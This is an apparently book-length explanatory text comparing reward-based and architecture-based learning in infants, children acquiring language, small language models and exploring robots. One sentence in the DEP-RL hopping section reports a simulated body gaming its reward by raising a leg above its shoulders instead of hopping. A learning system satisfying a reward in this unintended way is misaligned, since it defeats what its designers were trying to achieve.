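To distinguish a reward for progress from a mechanism triggered by surprise, an experimenter needs a toy that keeps surprising the infant but gives them nothing to learn. Suppose one car passes only through walls that have a hidden flap, and the infant can learn to spot the flap. Over three rounds of play, the infant's average prediction error might fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0. A second car passes through walls at random, so the error stays near 0.5 however long the infant plays.

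A mechanism triggered by surprise should make the infant lose interest in the first car and keep returning to the second. A progress reward should keep them with the first car while their prediction error is falling, and give them little reason to stay with the second once they find that their predictions do not improve. The test resembles the monkey's choice between a lock it can gradually learn to open and one that never opens.

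Stahl and Feigenson measured what infants did shortly after a surprise, when both explanations predict interest, so their measurements cannot distinguish the two. Even a clear preference for the learnable car would not show how the infant's brain uses progress. A fixed rule could end exploration whenever errors stop falling, without making the actions that led to progress more likely next time. To show that progress acts as a reward, an experimenter would have to change which actions lead to progress and check whether the infant's actions change to match.

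### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy parts of a demonstration that contribute nothing to the result, which psychologists call overimitation. Suppose an adult taps the lid of a box, opens a door in its side and takes out a toy. A child who overimitates taps the lid too, although this doesn't help open the door. Sloman's copying mechanism would do much the same, because it would put "tap the lid" into the store of desires without checking what the tapping was for.

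The child may have other reasons to tap. If they mistakenly believe that tapping helps to open the door, they should stop after seeing it open without tapping. If they are trying to get along with the adult, they should tap less when the adult has left the room. If they think tapping is the proper way to open such a box, a convention like shaking hands, they might tap even when alone and object when somebody else doesn't.

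Sloman's mechanism copies events regardless of who causes them, so an accidental demonstration would be a useful comparison. If a branch falls on the lid and the door swings open, the child has nobody to please and no custom to learn. A child who taps the lid afterwards may think the tap is necessary, or may have something like Sloman's mechanism. Showing the child that the door opens without a tap would help distinguish the two, because this should stop the tapping only if it came from the mistaken belief.

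These explanations are hard to classify as either reward or architecture. A child who copies more after receiving approval may be learning from reward, but learning a convention might involve no reward. A child watching somebody make bread cannot tell which of the seemingly useless steps matter, so copying every step lets the child rely on knowledge that a culture has accumulated, as Sloman thought learners must.

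Reward may still help a child achieve a goal once they have taken it up, as it seems to help the finch. A child could acquire the goal of tapping the lid just by copying, then improve each attempt by sensing how well the last one matched the adult's movement.

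## Children acquiring language

Nearly everything a child later learns from other people depends on copying their speech, whereas a child who copies an adult's useless tap on a box may never need to tap a box again. Sloman conjectured that the most important learning is architecture-based, and gave some aspects of children's language learning as his example. Language is a demanding test of this conjecture because reward theorists had claimed half a century earlier that reward could explain it.

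In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner treated speech as behaviour that other people reinforce. A child who says "milk" and gets milk becomes more likely to say it when thirsty. A child who sees a dog and says "dog" does so more readily if a parent approves. Parents accept rough attempts at first and then require better ones, which gradually shapes the child's speech.

In his 1959 review of B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky objected that Skinner's account could be made to fit any remark. He also denied that children need careful shaping through reward, since they pick up a great deal just by listening and watching. Children also understand and produce sentences that nobody has said before, so no reward can have strengthened those particular sentences.

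Skinner could reply that children extend a rewarded pattern to new cases, as when "want milk" leads to "want ball", but one sentence fits many patterns. A child who hears "the dog is hungry" and "is the dog hungry?" might conclude that a question moves the first "is" to the front, or that it moves the "is" of the main clause. These rules give different results for "the dog that is barking is hungry", and rewarding the short question favours neither because both rules produce it.

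### Language as a way of getting things

Silver and colleagues propose a modern version of the reward view, in which language in its full richness arises because speaking and understanding bring reward. This version does not require parents to shape each sentence. An agent that understands "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" can get a dog to bring it something. More elaborate language skills help an agent negotiate for food or build relationships.

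"Reward Is Enough" accepts that systems trained to predict text have made progress on many problems of grammar and meaning, but doubts that prediction alone is sufficient for the rest of language. It gives three examples of what prediction may miss. Two people carrying an awkward object combine words with gestures and with what they can both see. A salesperson chooses words to increase sales. A new disease may require conversations unlike anything in existing texts.

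These examples mostly concern the use of language, which reward explains well. Grammar is harder to explain by reward, because listeners often respond in the same way to a good sentence and a bad one. Suppose a cup of milk is worth 10 points to a child and the effort of saying each word subtracts 0.5. "Want milk" is then worth 9, and "I want some milk" is worth 8. A child who learned only from this reward would keep using the shorter sentence.

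Some grammar affects what a child gets. "Daddy push me" and "me push Daddy" should have different results on a swing, so a child could learn word order from those results. But children also learn to say "went" instead of "goed", which seldom changes what happens next.

### What parents approve of

Parents could make up for this by rewarding good grammar directly. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for such rewards in transcripts of young children talking with their parents, and found that approval depended mainly on whether what the child said was true. Parents accepted ungrammatical sentences that were accurate and objected to grammatical ones that were false.

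Researchers have since looked for subtler signals. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) reviews proposals that children learn from responses such as "okay", which suggests that the parent understood, and "what?", which suggests a problem. These responses are far more common than explicit corrections. But they apply to the whole sentence, so they don't identify the mistake, and a parent may say "what?" because of a mispronounced word rather than a grammatical error.

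A calculation shows how slowly a child would learn from such a signal. Suppose parents say "what?" after 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones. Hearing "what?" multiplies the odds that a sentence was wrong by 0.20/0.12 ≈ 1.67, and not hearing it multiplies them by 0.80/0.88 ≈ 0.91. After an ungrammatical sentence, the logarithm of the odds therefore changes on average by

0.20 × ln(1.67) + 0.80 × ln(0.91) ≈ 0.026

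Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 requires the log odds to change by ln(20) ≈ 3.0, which takes about 115 uses of the same wrong form. A child may well say "goed" that often, so the signal has some value, but it would help little with rarer mistakes.

Parents also repeat children's sentences in corrected form, as Liu and colleagues note, citing work by Chouinard and Clark. If a child says "he goed home" and their father answers "yes, he went home", the child hears the right form and can compare it with their own. The reply is a correction because it provides the right form, but it would be misleading as a reward because the father said "yes" to a sentence with an error in it.

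*Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* (2026) examines four kinds of feedback that help children learn to ask and answer questions. Caregivers reformulate what the child said, affirm it, give examples, or model adult behaviour. Only affirmation purely evaluates what the child said, so evidence that feedback helps children is not enough to show that they learn from reward.

### Finding words and their meanings

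Before children can learn how words combine, they have to pick out individual words, and fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words. In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants a continuous stream of invented words for two minutes. The infants then listened for different lengths of time to words from the stream and to sequences that spanned a word boundary. They had apparently learned which syllables belonged together, although nobody had rewarded them for it.

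The only clue in the stream was how well each syllable predicted the next. The transitional probability from syllable x to syllable y is

P(y | x) = (times y follows x) / (times any syllable follows x)

Take a short stream of 14 syllables:

ba do ku pi te ga ba do te ga ku pi ba do

"Do" follows "ba" all three times "ba" occurs, so the probability of "do" after "ba" is 3/3 = 1. Two of the three occurrences of "do" have a syllable after them, "ku" in one case and "te" in the other, so the probability of each after "do" is 1/2. "Pi" always follows "ku" and "ga" always follows "te", while the syllables after "pi" and "ga" vary. A learner that places a word boundary wherever the probability drops to 1/2 will find the words "bado", "kupi" and "tega".

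The learner could also do this without counting. Suppose it starts every prediction at 0. Each time a syllable arrives, the learner moves its prediction for that syllable halfway to 1 and its predictions for the other possible next syllables halfway to 0. Its prediction of "do" after "ba" rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. Its prediction of "ku" after "do" rises to 0.5, then falls to 0.25 when "te" comes instead. This rule uses corrections and no reward, because the syllable that arrives shows what the right prediction would have been.

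The infants may have enjoyed listening, which could have kept them attentive. But as with the mice in virtual corridors, a general reward does not explain why the infants learned these particular patterns.

Real speech is harder to divide into words. Many common English words have only one syllable, so in "look at the dog" every transition between syllables crosses a word boundary. Infants must use other clues as well, such as stress and words they already know. The experiment shows that they can learn from one kind of pattern, but it doesn't show that they find most words this way.

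Children also have to connect words with things. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on video and speech from a head-mounted camera worn by one young child. Its learning rule, which used no reward, strengthened the match between words and images that occurred together and weakened other matches. The network could then pick out pictures of some everyday objects by name.

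The network benefited from the child's choices about where to go and where to look, and reward may have guided those choices.

### A new sign language in Nicaragua

Children sometimes learn more structure than the people around them use. Until the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua mostly lived apart from one another and communicated with their families through improvised gestures. New schools in Managua then brought many of them together. The teachers focused on Spanish, but the children developed a shared system of signs. Children who arrived later learned these signs from the older ones and made the system more regular.

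To describe an event such as a ball rolling down a hill, the first signers often showed the rolling and the descent in a single gesture, as hearing people do when they gesture while speaking. Later groups more often used one sign for rolling and another for going down. Spoken languages also divide events into reusable parts, such as "roll" in "roll up" and "down" in "climb down".

Communicative success is unlikely to be the reward that led children to adopt the first separate signs for rolling and falling. Clearer signs should spread, because a signer whom others understand gets what they want. But a single gesture already shows quite clearly that the ball rolled downhill, and two separate signs might suggest that it rolled first and fell afterwards. The main advantage of separate signs is that signers can recombine them, and this could hardly have motivated the first ones because it helps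 most once a community has many such signs.

The age pattern also gives some support to an architecture-based account. The older signers had spent more years being understood or misunderstood, yet the younger ones made most of the changes. However, adults generally learn new grammar less well than children, and the ability to learn grammar from reward might also decline with age.

Contact between the children was clearly important, since those who lived apart had not created a full language. But contact could have helped because other children rewarded signs, because they provided signs to learn from, or both. An inborn tendency to break events into parts could have shaped how children learned from those signs. A learner that only tried to predict its input would have reproduced the older signers' gestures, so any explanation without reward needs a bias of this kind.

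### Babbling and the timing of a parent's response

The best evidence that reward helps children learn language comes from infants who cannot yet talk. In 2003, Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West asked mothers of eight-month-olds to respond to their infants by smiling, moving closer and touching them. In one group, the mothers responded immediately after their infants made a sound. In the other, each mother responded at the times when a mother in the first group had responded, so her responses were unrelated to her own infant's sounds.

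This second group was a yoked control, which received as much attention as the first group but not in response to the infants' sounds. Infants whose mothers responded promptly began to produce more mature sounds, including more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. The control infants did not show this improvement. In a similar comparison, chicks imprinted equally well whether or not their own actions made the object appear, so babbling, unlike imprinting, seems to depend on its consequences.

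The mothers smiled at and touched their infants in response to sounds in general, not only the more mature ones. These responses look like a reward because they contained no example of a better sound. But if crude sounds and clear syllables earn the same reward, it could make the infant babble more, and something else must explain why the babbling improved. Perhaps infants try harder sounds once they find that their voice affects people.

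Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade later had some mothers respond to their infants' babbling with simple vowels and others with words made of consonants and vowels. Infants shifted their babbling towards the kind of sound they heard, but only when the speech came promptly after their own sounds. This works rather like a substitution test, and the result fits better with infants learning from the information in the speech than from reward. A reward would strengthen the sound the infant had just made, but these infants shifted towards the sounds their mothers made.

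A prompt response may therefore enable infants to learn from the mother's speech, as dopamine may enable a finch to memorise his tutor's song. Reward could still play a part in the practice that follows, if infants enjoy hearing themselves sound more like her.

Studies of emotion and word learning have the same ambiguity. *Dynamic Interaction of Affect and Language in Children's Home Environments* (2026) used several days of audio recordings and mood reports, and found that toddlers were more likely to know words they had heard more often in moments of positive mood or high arousal. Good moods might reward children for attending to speech, but arousal could improve memory without acting as a reward. Families may also use familiar words more when everyone is cheerful.

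### Language models with a child's share of words

Researchers can test how social responses affect grammar by training language models with and without them, an experiment they cannot run on children. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, limits training text to 100 million words, an amount comparable to what people hear while acquiring language. Most entries learn by predicting missing or upcoming words. The text contains the correct word, so the learning rule can compute a correction from it without a reward.

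Such models learn a good deal of grammar. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that models from the 2024 BabyLM competition had learned diverse grammatical constructions, including hard cases that look the same on the surface. Models that represented constructions better tended to do better on the competition's other tests.

But prediction from transcripts may not be enough for everything children learn. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which models trained on speech to children failed to learn reliably how questions depend on sentence structure. The models preferred rules based on word order, which can turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children may have a better inborn mechanism for this, or they may use information that transcripts leave out,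 and neither would have to involve reward.

In 2025, the competition added a track in which a larger model could act as a teacher. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the track's winning entry learned from reward. The student model completed a story, and the teacher scored it for coherence, readability and creativity. The entry averaged 37.6 across the tests, compared with 37.3 for the track's baseline, whose teacher rewrote the student's text. The main track's best baseline, which learned only by prediction, averaged 43.5.

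These numbers do not isolate the effect of reward, because the models also had different architectures. A plain GPT-2 model trained by prediction averaged 36.2, slightly below the reward-trained winner. Still, Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary training on text. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 competition would drop the separate track, though entrants may still use a teacher. The track had attracted too few entries, and none had beaten the models in the main track.

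### Rewarding a model for conversation

An average over many tests could hide an improvement in conversation. Padovani and colleagues looked for such an improvement in a small model they had trained on 10 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers. The model chose a child's real reply over an unrelated one 64.3% of the time.

They then trained copies of the model with four rewards. The first counted words in common with a reply from a larger model, and the second measured similarity of meaning. The third was a score out of 5 from a language model, and the fourth depended on the probability the larger model assigned to the reply. After this training, the copies chose the real reply between 60.6% and 63.7% of the time, and none did better on Zorro, a grammar test with vocabulary suited to children.

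Another copy learned from pairs of replies, one that a child had really given and one chosen at random. Training made the real reply more probable relative to the random one. This copy chose the real reply in 68.4% of new pairs, although its grammar did not improve either. Engineers often group this method with reward-based training, but here the learning rule had access to the right answer, so the gain came from something closer to correction. The test also used the same kind of choice that the model had practised.

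The other rewards may have failed partly because of how the researchers used them. Training was sometimes unstable, and Padovani and colleagues, who describe the work as a pilot study, had not searched extensively for good settings. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) found noticeable gains in dialogue when a model received continuing preference feedback, but only limited gains from a fixed set of demonstrations. Its best method also kept the model close to the teacher's examples, so it combined feedback with information about what to say.

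Two other experiments that Padovani and colleagues review came closer to rewarding communication itself. In one, a model earned a reward when its summary of a passage enabled a second model to answer a question about the passage. This changed what the first model wrote but did not improve its scores on language tests. In the other, a student model earned more reward the further along in training its text seemed, and it learned words better than models trained in the ordinary way. However, it also continued to learn by prediction and saw a teacher's examples, so reward was only part of its training.

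### Models rewarded by simulated parents

Parents' real responses might teach grammar better than scores from a language model. In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi rewarded a model for sentences that were unlikely to make a parent ask for clarification. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) proposed a similar scheme for the BabyLM competition, with a reward of 0 for a sentence that would prompt a request for clarification and 1 otherwise. According to Padovani and colleagues, Nikolaus and Fourtassi's model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but its results on grammar tests were mixed or unchanged.

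Liu and colleagues extended the method to several kinds of response. They first trained small language models on up to 10 million words of speech to children, leaving out what the children said. For each kind of response, they trained a reward model on real conversations to predict how a parent would respond to a child's sentence. The language models then generated sentences and learned from the predicted responses.

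The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the probability that a generated sentence is grammatical, compared with the same kind of model without reward.

| Response that earned more reward | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Not asking for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledging what the child said | +1.7 | +1.7 |
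| Showing positive emotion | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The changes for acknowledgement were not statistically significant. The largest gain probably occurs because parents are more likely to reuse a sentence structure when it is correct. If a child says "I eat" and a parent answers "Mommy eats too", the reward strengthens a correct pattern even though the parent was not trying to teach grammar.

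Liu and colleagues suggest that the largest loss arose because parents stay especially close to a child's meaning when correcting the child's grammar. When a child says "he goed home", a parent may reply "he went home", and a model that learns only from the closeness of the reply is rewarded for "goed". A child who used the same reply as information could learn the right form.

Some rewards improved other aspects of speech. The reward for positive emotion led to longer sentences, and the reward for staying close to the child's meaning led to more content words. But none of the rewards based on parents' responses reliably improved the models' scores on two grammar tests, Zorro and a broader test called BLiMP. These tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. The rewards may therefore have made the models use already-learned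 correct patterns more often without teaching them new rules. Liu and colleagues caution that the tests cover only some of the mistakes children make in speech.

They also tried an artificial reward that directly penalised grammatical errors, and this improved both the generated sentences and the test scores. So reward can teach grammar when somebody grades the grammar accurately and consistently. Brown and Hanlon looked for that kind of reward in parents' approval and did not find it.

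Reward therefore explains why children talk, what they choose to say and how they adapt it to a listener better than it explains how they learn grammar. It may also help to keep infants babbling. Mechanisms that learn from patterns and corrections explain more than reward does about how children find words, link them to objects and learn most grammatical rules, though nobody has identified the learning rules that children's brains use. Children need words and some grammar before they can persuade or negotiate, so language supports Sloman's stronger conjecture better than birdsong does.

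## Robots that explore with and without a reward

A robot's learning rule is easier to identify than a child's, because engineers write it and anyone with the code can check whether it uses a reward. Robots also have bodies that fall over and get stuck, so they face some of the same problems as young animals. Engineers have built some robots that explore for an intrinsic reward and others that explore without any reward. Many recent robots learn first by imitating people and then from reward.

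### Learning progress as a reward

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, wanted a robot to find its own activities and move on to harder ones, as infants do. Their robot predicts what its sensors will register after each action and records the size of its error. Rewarding large errors could encourage such a robot to explore what it has yet to learn, but it could also get stuck on errors that never shrink. It might keep driving into a wall because it cannot predict exactly how it will bounce, or sit in front of a screen showing random noise.

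Oudeyer and colleagues instead rewarded the recent fall in error:

learning progress = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

Here ē(t) is the average squared error over roughly the last 25 predictions, and ē(t − τ) is the same average τ predictions earlier, with τ typically 15. Progress is positive while predictions are improving, and zero when they are already perfect or cannot improve.

Suppose a robot can ring a bell, hit a hanging toy or watch a noisy screen. The table gives its average error in successive sessions of each activity.

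| Activity | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringing the bell | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hitting the toy | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Watching the screen | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

After two sessions with each, progress is 0.30 for the bell, 0.15 for the toy and 0 for the screen, so the robot goes back to the bell. In the third session with the bell, progress drops to 0.08, so the robot switches to the toy. A robot rewarded for large errors would choose the screen every time.

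The robot has to compare errors within one kind of activity. If it kept a single list of errors, its error would appear to fall from 0.95 to 0.10 when it moved from the screen to the second session with the bell. The robot would receive a reward of 0.85 for switching activities, although it had learned nothing from the switch.

Oudeyer and colleagues did not tell the robot which kinds of activity there were. The robot begins with one region that covers every combination of sensor readings and actions, and stores its experiences there. When a region holds too many experiences, the program splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible. Each region has its own predictor and list of prediction errors. The robot usually picks the action whose region is the one where predictions have recently improved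 most, and sometimes acts at random.

The reward affects which actions the robot takes, and therefore what it experiences, but the predictor does not use the reward. In these experiments, the predictor stores examples and bases each prediction on the most similar ones. Given the same experiences, it would learn in the same way if the reward were always zero.

### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues first simulated a two-wheeled robot that could make sounds near a toy. Some pitches made the toy move at random, others made it jump to the robot, and the rest made it stop, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump to it, because the toy's distance was then easy to predict. It then moved on to the stationary toy, which was harder to predict, and rarely made the sounds that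 produced random movement. Over 100 runs, it learned to predict the distance to the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, although it was slower at first because it spent its early steps on the easy sounds.

They then put a real robot, a Sony AIBO robot dog, on a baby's play mat. It had ready-made movements for turning its head, hitting with a leg, and crouching to bite. Its sensors registered only whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. In one run it first looked around, then bit in all directions, then hit in all directions. Later it concentrated on looking at one object, then on biting the toy that fitted in its mouth, and finally on hitting the toy that could swing.

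Each run with the real robot took hours, so the researchers used the robot's data to build a simulation, which they ran 200 times. In every run the simulated robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and in 78% it did the same with hitting. Only 34% of runs followed the full progression from looking, to misdirected biting and hitting, to biting and hitting the right toys.

Nobody rewarded the robot specifically for biting a toy, so this is good evidence that one general reward can lead a learner through several skills. However, the play mat was an easy setting because the toys came to rest before each new action, so the robot never had to learn that an action now could make something possible later.

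### Four rewards on one Lego robot

The choice of intrinsic reward may matter less than the robot's body and learning system. *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) compared different rewards on the same robot with the same learning rule. The robot was a Lego "crab" with one motor for its left legs and one for its right, and it learned by Q-learning.

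The first reward favoured novel sensor readings, and the second favoured moderately novel ones, which Merrick called interesting. The third rewarded competence and stayed high until the robot had almost finished learning about a situation. The fourth was a random number. The robot did five runs with each reward, each lasting 4,000 steps, or about half an hour.

The robots rewarded for novelty, interest or competence spent significantly more time repeating regular cycles of movement than the robot with random rewards. Merrick found no significant difference among the three in the time spent on cycles, but the novelty reward most often led to cycles of three actions, and the interest and competence rewards to cycles of two. The robot with random rewards most often learned to hold a single posture. The reward therefore affected what the robot learned, but not very much.

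None of the rewards got the crab to walk, and it mostly learned to raise and lower its legs. In earlier work, a simpler robot with a single motor for all its legs had learned to walk using a variant of the competence reward. Merrick concluded that the crab had reached the limits of these simple rewards and of the basic learning system, which could store only one pattern of behaviour at a time.

Novelty worked at least as well as interest despite noisy sensors, which seems to conflict with Oudeyer and colleagues' worry about noise. Merrick explains that a random reading rarely repeats often enough for the robot to learn to seek it. A noisy screen is a bigger problem because it stays in the same place, so the robot can learn to return to it.

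### A rule that links one movement to the next

All of Merrick's robots received some reward, even if it was random. Der and Martius (2015), in *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence*, removed reward altogether. Their robots have a very simple controller, a single layer of artificial neurons that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands:

yᵢ = tanh(Σⱼ Cᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ)

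Here xⱼ is the angle sensor j measures at its joint, and yᵢ is the target angle the controller sends to motor i. Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from that sensor to that motor, and hᵢ is an adjustable offset. The function tanh keeps every command between −1 and 1. All the connection strengths start at zero.

In the simplest case, the learning rule is

τ × (rate of change of Cᵢⱼ) = vᵢ(now) × vⱼ(a moment ago) − Cᵢⱼ

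where v is the speed at which a joint angle is changing. The product is positive if joint i now moves in the direction in which joint j moved just before, and negative if it moves the opposite way. The last term makes old connections fade unless new movements renew them, and τ sets how quickly all of this happens. Der and Martius sum up the rule as "chaining together what changes together."

Suppose a robot's left hip swings forward at a speed of 0.5, and a moment later its right hip swings back at 0.4. The product of the two velocities is 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.20, so the connection from the left hip's sensor to the right hip's motor moves from zero towards −0.20. The next time the left hip is forward, this connection pushes the right hip back. A movement that began by accident, perhaps because the robot slipped, can become a regular swing.

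On its own, the fading term would usually bring the robot to a stop, so the program keeps rescaling the connections to hold their overall strength near a set value, κ (kappa). Movement dies out if κ is too small and becomes chaotic if it is too large. In some experiments, the offset hᵢ also drifts opposite to the motor command, which pulls joints away from their limits and encourages rhythmic movement.

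The full rule replaces vᵢ with the output of an inverse model, which estimates the motor commands that could have caused the change the sensors registered. In the humanoid robot, each motor has its own sensor, so the model passes each speed on unchanged. An older rule multiplied the sensor speeds by changes in the commands the controller had sent. The new rule instead uses what happened to the body, so a push or an obstacle can also change the controller.

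Der and Martius compared an older learning rule with a new one on a simulated six-legged robot. The older rule could not start when the connections were set to zero. When they gave it the connections that the new rule had produced after ten seconds, the robot settled into a state that even a strong push did not change. Under the new rule, the robot moved differently after the push.

This rule contains no reward. The product of two speeds can be negative, but that means only that the joints moved in opposite directions, not that the movement was bad. The rule doesn't correct errors either, because it has no right answer to compare the movement with. In this respect it resembles the Hebbian networks that model imprinting in chicks.

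### Crawling, walking and turning a wheel

A simulated humanoid with 18 joints started upright and fell to the floor. The impact moved its joints slightly, which gave the rule initial movements to act on. These grew into a swaying of the hips, and after several minutes the robot was crawling steadily forward. With weaker arms, it developed a lower crawl. The robot crawled forward because of the shape of its body, as its lower legs made it hard to move backwards on hands and knees.

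The six-legged robot needed more help. Its body is nearly the same front to back, and in most runs it only swayed or jumped on the spot. Der and Martius added delayed sensor readings and set the inverse model by hand to favour certain relations between the legs, such as neighbouring legs on the same side swinging in opposite directions. The robot began to walk within seconds and later changed between several gaits. After its front legs got stuck on an obstacle, it switched to the tripod gait common in insects. Der and Martius had supplied part of the solution, but not a complete gait.

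In another experiment, Der and Martius fixed the humanoid's hands to the cranks of a heavy wheel. The robot pushed and pulled irregularly at first but eventually turned the wheel steadily. This worked only if the wheel was heavy enough for its momentum to push back on the arms. With a robot at each crank, the two came to turn the wheel together, although each sensed the other only through the forces on the wheel.

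The robot had no description of a turning wheel as something to achieve, so it had no motive in Sloman's sense, although Der and Martius say that it found a task from an observer's point of view. If somebody had detached its hands from the cranks, it would not have reached for them again. It could not plan, or choose crawling over swaying in order to get somewhere.

The robot also had no lasting memory of its skills, because new movements overwrote the connections behind old ones. The researchers could restore a gait by saving the connections during that gait and reloading them later, but the robot could not do this itself. All these robots were simulated, and the researchers chose κ and τ for each experiment.

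This supports Sloman's claim about learning more than his claim about motives. A controller can organise a complicated body without any reward, and a similar rule might explain some of the walking infants do in rooms with nothing to reach. Der and Martius suggest that such a rule probably evolved, because it is simple and useful, but this is speculation, since nobody has shown that animals have it.

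The AIBO started with ready-made movements and learned what they did to the objects around it, while the humanoid developed its own movements but learned nothing about what they were good for.

### Exploring without reward and learning with it

In *DEP-RL*, Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022) combined the Der and Martius rule with reinforcement learning to control simulated bodies with many muscles. Reinforcement learners usually explore by adding random variation to their actions, which works badly when many muscles move the same joint.

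Suppose n muscles share the work at one joint, each contributes 1/n of the total force, and each receives an independent random command with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the pushes and pulls cancel, and the standard deviation of the total force is

1/√n

When many muscles receive independent random signals, the signals mostly cancel out and the limb barely moves. Relative to a single signal, the typical size of their average is 1 with one muscle, 0.1 with 100, and about 0.04 with 600, roughly the number in a human body. If the muscles vary together, the average can stay near 1 however many there are. The Der and Martius rule produces this coordinated variation. In a simulated arm with up to 600 artificial controls, it moved the hand through the whole area it could reach, and ordinary kinds of random noise did not.

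Adding the two controllers' commands together produced chaotic movement, so Schumacher and colleagues alternated between the controllers. The reward-free rule controls the body for an initial period while the reinforcement learner stores what happens. After that, the reinforcement learner is usually in control, but the reward-free rule takes over at random moments for a fixed time.

The table compares the same reinforcement learner with and without the reward-free rule. The figures are averages over all of training, so they reflect both how fast each version learned and how well it performed by the end.

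| Task | Measure | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a 6-muscle arm | success rate | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Reaching with a 50-muscle human arm | success rate | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Reaching with a 52-muscle ostrich neck | success rate | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Hopping with a human body | total reward | 0 | 472 |
| Running with a 120-muscle ostrich | total reward | 4,064 | 4,432 |
| Running with an 18-muscle human body | total reward | 1,395 | 1,601 |

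The hopping task shows most clearly what the reward-free rule contributes. The simulated human received a reward of 1 only while its centre of mass was above 1.08 metres. Without the rule, it never got that high, so it had no reward to learn from. The rule sometimes produced movements that reached that height, and the reinforcement learner could then make them more common.

The reward still determined what the robot learned, though not always as the researchers intended. In four of five runs, the robot learned to hop robustly. In the fifth, it raised a leg above its shoulders, which also lifts the centre of mass.

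The rule helped less when rewards were easier to find. The running bodies received a reward for speed at every step, and the difference for the human runner was not statistically significant. However, all five of its runs with the rule ended in a gait with alternating legs, compared with one of five without it. For the ostrich neck, a technique called hindsight replay did nearly as well. It treats whatever place the beak reached as the goal, so the learner gets rewards even for misses. With hindsight replay, the neck succeeded 88% of the time without the rule and 90% with it.

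Schumacher and colleagues do not report how the reward-free rule performs by itself on these tasks, so the table does not show how much reward adds to it. But the rule has no information about where the target is, so it could reach one only by chance. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for controlling full-body muscle models, still includes the combined method in its comparisons.

### Robots that copy people and then practise

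The most versatile robot controllers now learn from people before they learn from reward. Many are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that engineers generally train them by imitation. A person performs a task with the robot, often by remote control, and the network learns by correction, without reward, to predict the person's action at each moment.

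Imitation alone often produces fragile skills. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that small errors build up over hundreds of actions and take the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered. If each action has a 99.5% chance of keeping the robot on course, the chance of staying on course for 200 actions is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. A reward for finishing the task addresses this directly because it depends on the outcome of the whole sequence.

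Reinforcement learning can greatly improve on what a robot learns by imitation. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a real robot attempted four tasks after learning by imitation, and again after reinforcement learning that used feedback from a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change.

| Task | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% |
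| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% |

These are the developers' own figures, but other groups find similar gains. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study in which training with reward raised success from about 78% to 94% in familiar settings and from about 55% to 75% in unfamiliar ones. In the paper's own replication, the reward-trained model did about as well as in the original study. The imitation model did better than it had in that study, but still clearly worse than the reward-trained model.

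Even the largest gains from reward depend on imitation, and whatever the network learned before it, to bring the robot close enough to success. *VLA-Precision* (2026) mentions a method that raised success from 4% to 97% after a single demonstration. If the robot receives a reward only when it succeeds, the initial 4% matters a great deal. In 100 attempts, a robot with a 4% chance of success has a 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If its chance were one in a million, it would almost certainly get no reward in those 100 attempts, like the simulated human that never hopped.

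Reward can also remove habits that a robot copied from people. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) tested two versions of a controller on closing a real drawer. The version trained by imitation sometimes rotated the gripper before pushing, as the human operators had done, although this did not help. Sloman's copying machine would also have kept this useless step. The version that had also practised for reward in simulation pushed the drawer more directly, but both versions succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts.

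What the robot learns from reward may not carry over far beyond the tasks it practised. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) rewarded its model for success in one simulator and then tested it on others. On the tests outside its reward training, success rose by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The paper describes this as mild positive transfer, but changes this small could easily be chance. At least the reward training did not damage what the model had learned by imitation.

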